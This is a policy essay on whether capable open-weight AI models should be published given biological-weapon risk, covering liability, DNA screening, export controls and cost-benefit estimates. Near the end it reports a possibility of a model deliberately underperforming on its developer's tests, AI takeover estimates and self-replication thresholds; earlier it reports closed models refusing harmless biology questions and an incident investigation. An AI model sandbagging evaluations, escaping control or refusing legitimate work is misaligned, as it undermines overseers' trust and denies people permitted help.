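This approach suits biology better than a single pass mark. If a model is too risky to publish but valuable to vaccine researchers, the developer could give verified laboratories hosted access and publish a version without the advanced virology. Özcan and colleagues would also let a developer widen access as evidence of safety accumulated, so an early restriction need not be permanent.

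The last step, full publication, is difficult because developers cannot move published weights back to a stricter tier. Evidence from the earlier tiers may also mislead, because vetted scientists behave differently from anonymous users and do not usually retrain a model to make it dangerous. A regulator would therefore need a separate worst-case test before allowing full publication, however well the model had behaved under controlled access.

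Tiers also need someone to vet users. Large companies can pay people to do this, but a university group that publishes a protein model may have no staff to check applications from hundreds of laboratories. Unless a public body did the checking, the group might keep a useful model to itself or publish it before the rules took effect.

### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

To encourage open release, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes to protect leading laboratories from antitrust liability if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models, but antitrust law can penalise competitors that work together.

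This would weaken the commercial reasons for keeping models closed, which have so far explained more decisions than biological risk has. If a company had promised to publish a model and an independent evaluator blocked the release on biological grounds, outsiders could also see that biological risk was the reason the model stayed closed.

American companies would get a more dependable supply of domestic open models, and competition among hosting firms would lower prices. The institute argues that some models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that releasing them would hurt their developers. It acknowledges that the range of such models may be narrow.

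But a schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory stood to lose its antitrust protection by missing a release date, it would want a quick and favourable result. The law could reduce this pressure by letting a laboratory keep its protection when a model failed for safety reasons, but a laboratory that preferred to stay closed might then want its model to fail. The evaluators would need their own biological threshold and enough independence to resist pressure to pass or fail a model. Laboratories could also refuse the bargain if they valued their model weights more than the antitrust protection.

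### Who could be liable for an attack

Governments can discourage open release without forbidding it, by making developers pay for harm done with their models. Making a biological weapon is already a crime. The PATRIOT Act, which followed the anthrax attacks of 2001, made it easier to prosecute people who possess dangerous agents without explicit proof that they intended to build a weapon (Fortune, 2026). These laws target the attacker, and a developer that publishes a general-purpose model without knowing of any plot is very unlikely to have committed the same crime.

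Victims would have more reason to sue the developer than the attacker, who is unlikely to have enough money to compensate them. In the United States they could argue negligence, which would require showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. Courts often hold that a third person's deliberate crime relieves the defendant of liability, but not always when the crime was foreseeable. A developer that had tested its model for help with biological weapons would struggle to claim that it had never considered the possibility of such a crime.

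In court, a company that ran a demanding worst-case test, acted on the result and kept good records would have evidence of care, while one that found serious uplift and published the weights anyway would have created strong evidence against itself. If courts were lenient toward developers that hadn't tested, some might avoid testing so as not to learn the results. A legal duty to test would remove that advantage.

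Proving causation would be difficult. The victims would have to find out which model the attacker had used, and a downloaded model leaves no records on its developer's servers. Even if investigators recovered the conversations from the attacker's computer, the developer could reply that another open model would have given the same help. This marginal-risk argument could protect every developer once several similar models were available. The developer of a closed model keeps records that could prove its model's part in an attack, so it may be easier to sue even though it had more means of preventing the harm.

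Responsibility could also fall on those who modify, run or host a model. Someone who removed a model's refusals and advertised that it would answer anything would be easier to hold responsible than the original developer. A cloud company that ran the altered model for paying customers could have monitored its use. A site that only stored the file would have known less, and US law broadly protects websites from liability for material that other people post, though whether that protection covers model weights is unsettled.

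A licence would do little to protect a developer from claims by people injured in an attack. MIT, Apache 2.0 and most company licences disclaim liability to the people who accept them, but an injured bystander has not accepted the licence and would not normally be bound by the disclaimer. A developer worried about such claims would therefore gain more from testing the model or withholding its weights than from rewriting the licence.

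European product liability is stricter in that victims need to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A new EU directive applies this rule to software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's open protein model would probably qualify for this exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would have a weaker claim. The directive can also treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, which could move responsibility to the person who removed a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether a court would call a model defective because a criminal had retrained it.

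Liability would affect large companies most. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage, and that the developer would certainly lose in court:

- The expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million.
- A developer with $1 trillion in assets has an expected liability of $100 million.
- A developer with $5 billion in assets has an expected liability of $500,000, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

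The larger company might filter its training data, buy insurance or keep the weights private. The smaller one would have little financial reason to do any of these, although its release would be equally dangerous. A developer outside the jurisdiction of the victims' courts might have none. Compulsory insurance would narrow this difference between domestic developers, but insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened and could bankrupt them.

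American lawmakers have so far concentrated on AI hacking rather than biological weapons. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create new claims against those responsible for AI hacking incidents. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. If the task force or a court concluded that developers owe a duty of care to the victims of biological attacks, company lawyers would probably ask for stronger evidence before approving an open release. That could affect Meta or Google as much as a formal licensing rule, but a small laboratory with few assets could carry on much as before.

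## Controls on DNA orders, exports and hosting sites instead of on release

Besides restricting models and their developers, governments can put controls on the suppliers and online services an attacker might use. Someone planning a biological attack with a model's help still has to obtain materials, and may need a site to download the model from and rented computers to run it on. A DNA seller can refuse a suspicious buyer whether the buyer's instructions came from Claude, a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook. If such checks worked well, there would be less reason to keep a capable model's weights private.

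| Measure | What it can stop | What it misses | Does it work once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Purchases of dangerous DNA and RNA | Sellers that don't screen, older machines, other sources of material | Yes |
| Export controls on models | Foreign access to closed models | Domestic users and published weights | No |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Some training of new models | Models that already exist | Only by delaying later models |
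| Removal by hosting sites | Casual downloads | Private copies and other sites | Partly |
| Checks by cloud companies | Misuse on their own machines | Models on private hardware | Partly |

### How a seller checks an order

Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies, and some make it on site with a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening starts with software that compares each ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The seller also checks who the customer is. A match alone is weak evidence of misuse, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order the same sequence as an attacker. Official US guidance, summarised on ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page, therefore recommends that sellers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives such a sequence, and that all parties keep records of the transfer.

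DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of a virus showed that the technology could be misused. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from sellers that screen, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

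While the replacement was overdue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for a stronger measure, a law requiring screening across the whole industry. They made the request in a June 2026 open letter, also signed by scientists, security experts and manufacturers of synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also wanted sellers to keep records of their sales, which could help investigators after an attack even if screening had failed.

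AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other businesses operate. But the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. A seller that already pays for screening can gain from a law that makes its competitors pay too.

Supporters of the letter hoped it would help pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026. The bill would make sellers screen both orders and customers, but exempt clearly harmless products. It would also give the White House 90 days to assess the country's oversight of biological risks. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcomed that review because the government had rarely evaluated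 its earlier biosecurity policies, some of which would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its replacement rules on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how they work. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

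- run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by trying to get orders past them. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. The companies that run the screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. These authorities might then notice a customer who tries one seller after another.

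The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers. A new machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Without this rule, a laboratory could avoid the sellers' checks by making the DNA in-house.

A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

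### What screening misses

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from sellers that do not screen orders. Many sellers serve both federally and privately funded customers and may find it simplest to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A seller with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap is serious because an individual planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding.

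NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to any customer, US or foreign. NTI hopes Congress will pass it early in the session that starts in January 2027.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays criticisms of new US rules on synthetic DNA that other experts made to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the rules worthwhile but objected to the 50-nucleotide minimum, since someone could divide purchases among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones, but does not require it. She also pointed out that scientists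 can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for all the work it has to do quickly.

AI can also make screening less reliable. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and a biological design model can propose a protein whose sequence looks different. In October 2025 *Science* published research led by Microsoft that tested this on computers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the software missed some of the redesigned sequences. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous if someone made them. Screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

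When a DNA seller updates its screening software, the new version checks every later order, whereas a developer can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But the next biological design model may expose another weakness in the screening, so someone has to keep paying for tests and updates. Judging by their scores on ABC-Bench's screening task, language models may also become better at evading the checks.

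Even optimistic plans assume that some dangerous DNA orders will get through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because an attacker needs only one of the remaining suppliers, another goal is to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

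If one country requires screening, buyers can also still order from sellers elsewhere. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign sellers want access to the US market. This would have less effect on sellers with no American customers. Border checks are a weak substitute. US agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

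### Export controls stop at publication

US export rules generally exempt information that is already public, and the January 2025 rule on model weights likewise exempted open weights. *The open-weight paradox* says open weights were exempted because controls are hard to enforce after publication. The rule also excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

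According to Lawfare, the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the directive was an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on rules about military-intelligence uses. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

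The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. Z.ai had almost certainly prepared the release before the directive, but the timing helped its sales pitch. If a government can switch off closed models but not open ones, foreign customers have a reason to prefer open weights, and developers who want those customers have a reason to publish them.

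This episode does not show that the government could use the same power against the release of open weights. It could presumably send a similar letter about a model's biological abilities while the weights were still private. It is less clear that it could forbid publication, because the rules normally don't cover published information. A ban imposed after publication would mostly affect people who obey it. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous, and recommends judging each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and proposes banning models that fail a safety review, but acknowledges that such a ban is widely thought to be unenforceable.

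Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that people need and can get from only a few suppliers. Published weights are the opposite, since anyone who has them can share perfect copies. Advanced chips fit the definition much better, and large cloud services fit it to some extent.

Export law may also apply to what a model produces. A second article in Just Security points out that a foreign adversary does not need a model's weights if it can get controlled information by asking the model questions. A company that hosts a model could filter such answers or restrict who receives them, but no company can do either when someone abroad runs a downloaded copy.

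### Chips and distillation

Limits on chips affect who can train the next capable model. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies about the use of advanced chips to train Chinese models. The warning was not a regulation, but Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explains that it could still have legal force, because a company that has received it will struggle to claim ignorance of what its customer is doing, and knowing about it can trigger an export licence requirement.

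A shortage of chips might delay an open model with dangerous biological abilities, which would give DNA sellers and health services more time to prepare. It would not affect the copies people already have, and it would have little effect on biological design models, which take far less computation to train. A shortage could also encourage open release, because users who download the weights supply their own chips.

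Limits on distillation could cause a similar delay. If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying Claude or GPT models, stopping the copying would postpone the free release of models with comparable abilities. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the US government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The reason he gave was to protect investment in American models, so any biosecurity benefit would be a side effect.

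Sanctions on a developer would not remove its models from American computers. Some policymakers have considered banning access to Chinese open models altogether. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to an American startup's improved version hosted in Europe. It argues for acting against particular conduct instead. For biological risk, the practical objection is that a person willing to build a weapon would ignore the ban.

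### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A hosting site can remove a dangerous model, refuse to accept copies of it, or require users to log in before downloading it. Hugging Face already lets a model's publisher ask for contact details and approve each request for access. The site can then record which account downloaded which file. Investigators might use those records after an attack, but the records would not show who received a copy from the first user.

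Cloud companies can see more, depending on what they sell. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask a model. One that runs the model for its customers can also filter questions and answers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

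A rule for cloud companies could cover much of the ordinary use of open models. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to the National Law Review. Most of these users evidently prefer a hosted service to running the model themselves, and few individuals could run one as large as Kimi K3. The rule could therefore restore some of the monitoring that developers lose when they publish large models.

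It would work only if most hosts followed it. A customer whose cloud company refuses to answer can try another, perhaps in a different country, much as the disguised platform that Anthropic blocked turned to more permissive models. The checks don't work for smaller models, because someone who has downloaded one, such as Muse Glimmer, no longer needs a hosting site or a cloud company.

### RAND's layered defence

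Since each measure has gaps, RAND proposes combining them. Its strategy has four layers: manage access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect misuse early, and respond to an attack and trace it quickly enough to deter others. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the strategy includes nine measures, which cover biological tools and datasets as well as chatbots. Guerra, who led the work, was more concerned about open tools and data from universities than about those from drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

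A simple calculation shows how this could spread the burden. Suppose that each layer independently stops half of the attempts that reach it. The share that gets through all four is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If people can download a model with no effective safeguards and the first layer stops nobody, the share of attempts that succeed doubles to 12.5%. On these invented numbers, moderate improvements to the other three layers could make up for the loss, with each stopping about 60% of attempts instead of half.

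Losing the first layer could weaken the second, though, because a model that helps someone plan an attack might also help that person evade the screening of DNA orders. A well-funded state might get past both layers, so RAND relies more on early detection and attribution to deter states. Gronvall similarly regards DNA screening as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

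Better defences would not automatically change what developers publish. OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps novices, and that help is the same whether or not DNA sellers check their orders. A developer using Tse and colleagues' framework, by contrast, considers society's defences when setting its final threshold, so it might reasonably publish a more capable model after October 2027, when the new screening policy applies in full. But it would have to expect the screening to last as long as the weights remain in circulation, and a future administration can revise the policy.

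## What restriction costs, and what it gains when others keep publishing

Withholding weights affects everyone who uses open-weight models, whereas DNA screening hardly affects most of them. Very few of these users have any interest in weapons. Whether withholding the weights is worth the loss to them depends on what they used the models for and how soon another developer publishes an equally capable model.

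### What users lose

Higher prices are the easiest loss from restricting open release to measure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares prices on hacking tasks that an open model and an older closed model of similar ability both solved every time. In one comparison, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and openness explains only part of the difference, since a company can also sell a closed model cheaply. But once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model, so the developer can't easily charge much more than it costs to run.

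Open models save the most money on routine work. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it, but many people still pay for the best closed models, which keep making new tasks possible. A rule that kept only the most capable weights private would therefore preserve much of the savings, at least at first. Businesses still worry about losing these savings. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance cited lower costs across many industries when it lobbied lawmakers in December.

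Users who run a model on their own machines also keep their data private. A hospital, for instance, could analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company. UK AISI adds that the developer can't change or retire a model that someone has already downloaded. When Anthropic switched off Fable for everyone in June 2026, its customers had to find a replacement, but nobody could have switched off GLM-5.2 for a company running its own copy. Only users with suitable hardware get the full benefit. Those who use an open model through a cloud company still have to trust that company with their data, although they can move to another host.

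Independent safety researchers need a model's weights for some of their work, such as studying its internal activity, retraining it, or removing its refusals to find out what it can do. UK AISI's Model Transparency team depends on this kind of access. A developer could share private weights with selected researchers, but it would then be choosing who examines its product.

If developers restrict open release, biologists lose an alternative to closed models that refuse their questions. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Claude Fable quickly "seizes up" at a biology question, though it had since improved slightly. The news site Semafor made a similar complaint about simple questions. Nobody appears to have measured how much research these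 refusals have delayed or prevented.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of closed models failing legitimate users is from July 2026, when Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff had to submit real attack commands from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work.

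The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The advice suits its business, which is based on open models, but the company also said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

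A closed developer can reduce this problem by vetting users. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber Program, a form of managed access. Vetting helps organisations that apply before they need access. A laboratory that suddenly had to study a new virus might not have applied, and even with access it would have to send its data to another company.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

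Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions on open weights. More than 70 companies signed it at first, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

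Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compared open weights with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. Its signatories argued that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training it from scratch, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argued that competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers prices.

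The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix weaknesses when a model is open. They also called closed models dangerous, because a few companies become single points of failure whose mistakes outsiders cannot detect. All their examples of attack and defence came from computer security, and the letter contains nothing about biological weapons.

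Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later, in the post where he denied ever seeking a ban. He agreed with the signatories about access and customers' control, and about competition "at least for some use cases". He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as his example. He wanted mandatory tests to settle such questions before release.

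Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and many smaller signatories build products on models they don't have to pay for. Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Google and OpenAI have interests on both sides, because they sell closed models and publish some open ones. Axios reports that they signed after initially abstaining.

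Amodei's opposition to a ban counts somewhat in his favour, since he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. However, he supports a crackdown on distillation, which would also protect Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show who is right about attackers and defenders.

### Whether biology differs from computer security

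Even in computer security, the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face's investigation supports the letter, because its staff used an open model to respond to an attack as fast as the attackers moved. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because criminal groups can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

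Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment that illustrates his concern. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers. But the flaw stops being useful to them once users install the update, which may take only days or weeks.

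A vaccine takes much longer to reach people. An AI model might speed up its design, but developers still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate millions of people. Amodei treated Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as a sign that even the best case takes years. Vaccine developers also need public weights less than Hugging Face did, because most are known organisations that could get managed access before an epidemic. This would be harder for small laboratories in countries without an agreement.

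Biological attacks also take longer to prepare. A hacker with a capable model can start work from a laptop, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs materials and has to do the kind of laboratory work that most beginners in Active Site's trial failed at. Defenders therefore have more opportunities to stop a biological attack before it happens than they do with a hacking attack, but they have fewer good ways to respond afterwards.

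Amodei's argument is strongest for diseases that spread from person to person, because the harm keeps growing after the attack. It is weaker for toxins and non-contagious diseases, which can kill only the people they reach directly. The letter's signatories could accept this and still support publishing most models, provided those models give little help with contagious agents. Their general claim that openness favours defenders is much harder to support for a model that does give such help.

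### A worked example of marginal risk

Suppose a developer has a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack, and that publishing its weights would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. These numbers are illustrative.

expected deaths avoided = added yearly chance × deaths in an attack × years of delay

For one year, this gives 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000 expected deaths, which is an average over all possible outcomes. In 999 years out of 1,000, the release would cause no such attack, and in the remaining year a million people would die.

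Withholding the weights avoids this risk only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model.

| When an equal open model becomes available | Expected deaths avoided by withholding |
|---|---|
| It is already public | 0 |
| After 4 months | 333 |
| After 8 months | 667 |
| After 3 years | 3,000 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but withholding it saves between zero and 3,000 lives, depending on what other developers do.

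### How long the delay lasts

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, so on this measure open models have not been catching up.

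Other measurements give longer delays. UK AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. A four-month gap on public benchmarks would then be about eight months. Part of that difference may come from faults at the companies that host open models for private tests, which would make the models look worse than they are.

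None of these estimates is about biology, and UK AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other abilities. Still, they suggest that a leading closed developer acting alone would delay public access to its model's abilities by months rather than years. In the example, that delay would reduce expected deaths by hundreds rather than thousands.

Most developers would gain less from restriction. If Moonshot AI withheld a new model that was slightly better than any open one, its Chinese competitors might match it within weeks. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, two comparable open models appeared. Withholding a model that is behind the best open ones avoids almost no risk.

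The delay lasts longer for an attacker who wants to avoid cloud companies, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. Checks by cloud companies could therefore add some months to the delay, if enough companies carried them out.

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Four months is too short to produce a vaccine, so the delay would be more useful against biological attacks if it lasted until another defence was in place, such as wider screening of DNA orders.

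### What the example leaves out

Risk can accumulate over many releases, which the example treats separately. Suppose ten developers each publish a model in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of the same attack by 0.02 percentage points. Each release adds 200 expected deaths a year, which its developer might consider acceptable. Together the ten add 2,000 a year, twice as many as the single release in the example.

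A developer that compares its model only with the latest open models will not notice this increase. OpenAI used such comparisons for gpt-oss, alongside a fixed threshold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised them as "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, they wrote, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

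The example also leaves out the benefits lost while the weights are private. If an open model would have helped researchers produce a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and publishing the model four months later delayed the treatment by the same amount, about 333 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. That would cancel out the deaths the delay avoided. The loss would be smaller if the researchers used a closed model instead, as they might, but it could be close to the full amount if closed models refused their questions.

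The estimate also depends on uncertain inputs. If the added yearly chance of an attack were 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, four months of delay would avoid about 33 expected deaths. If it were one percentage point, the delay would avoid about 3,300. Nobody has good data for choosing among these figures, and experts' forecasts of the risk rest largely on judgement. The number of deaths an attack would cause is just as uncertain, because a few very large pandemics could account for most of the expected harm.

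### When to oppose open release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared the costs and benefits more fully. He estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such weights and closed models have strong safeguards.

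Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year from a pandemic of that size, so his total also depends on a higher chance, deadlier pandemics or both. He called the estimate quite uncertain.

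Greenblatt put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million. He doubted that making the weights public could add that much ordinary economic benefit beyond what access to the model provides. On these grounds alone, he would have considered release harmful.

He still concluded the release would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce the risk of takeover by letting researchers outside the AI companies study capable models and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

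This argument depends heavily on his estimate of the larger danger, as a rough calculation shows. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.02% of humanity, the reduction would have to be about one part in 16, which is far less plausible.

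Even for those who share Greenblatt's estimate, release has to reduce the danger on balance. He acknowledged that open weights could also increase it by helping outsiders build more capable AI. If that effect were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, release would be harmful on both counts.

He would not campaign for the release of such models, which he said would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thought people mainly concerned about AI takeover should not campaign against it either, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would lose them political support. He thought they should instead press companies to keep their existing safety promises, remove dangerous virology from training data and support better DNA screening. He guessed that filtering or unlearning might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much better screening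 could remove most of it at this level of ability.

Greenblatt expected to consider open release harmful once models could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
- copy themselves and operate without human help;
- speed up research into new biological weapons, though he was less certain about this case.

He would also see less benefit in open release if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

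### Replies to Greenblatt

One commenter argued that safety researchers hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which are cheaper to run and would become dangerous later. If so, a developer could publish a small model, withhold the large one, and keep most of the benefit to research. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The objection matters because Greenblatt's whole case for release depends on that benefit.

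Other commenters questioned the number of likely attackers, because terrorists already have simple ways to cause great damage and rarely use them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Greenblatt answered that his probability estimate was already low, and that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify it. The rarity of past attacks counts against a much higher estimate, but most people who might want to attack have never had expert help.

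Some commenters also thought Greenblatt had left out some dangers of release. A wave of biological attacks could make governments worse at handling AI, and a state such as North Korea could adapt a model that it could not have built itself. A dangerous model might also deliberately do badly on its developer's tests and then spread after release. These objections apply to the part of the calculation that Greenblatt counted as a benefit, so even a small effect could change his conclusion.

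Scott Alexander also advised against campaigning for a ban on open weights, because he expected a small biological attack to cause a panic and a ban before a large attack could happen. He argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that governments are bad at preparing for disasters and quick to react to them. The typical biological attack by people outside government has killed nobody, and AI would presumably make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective.

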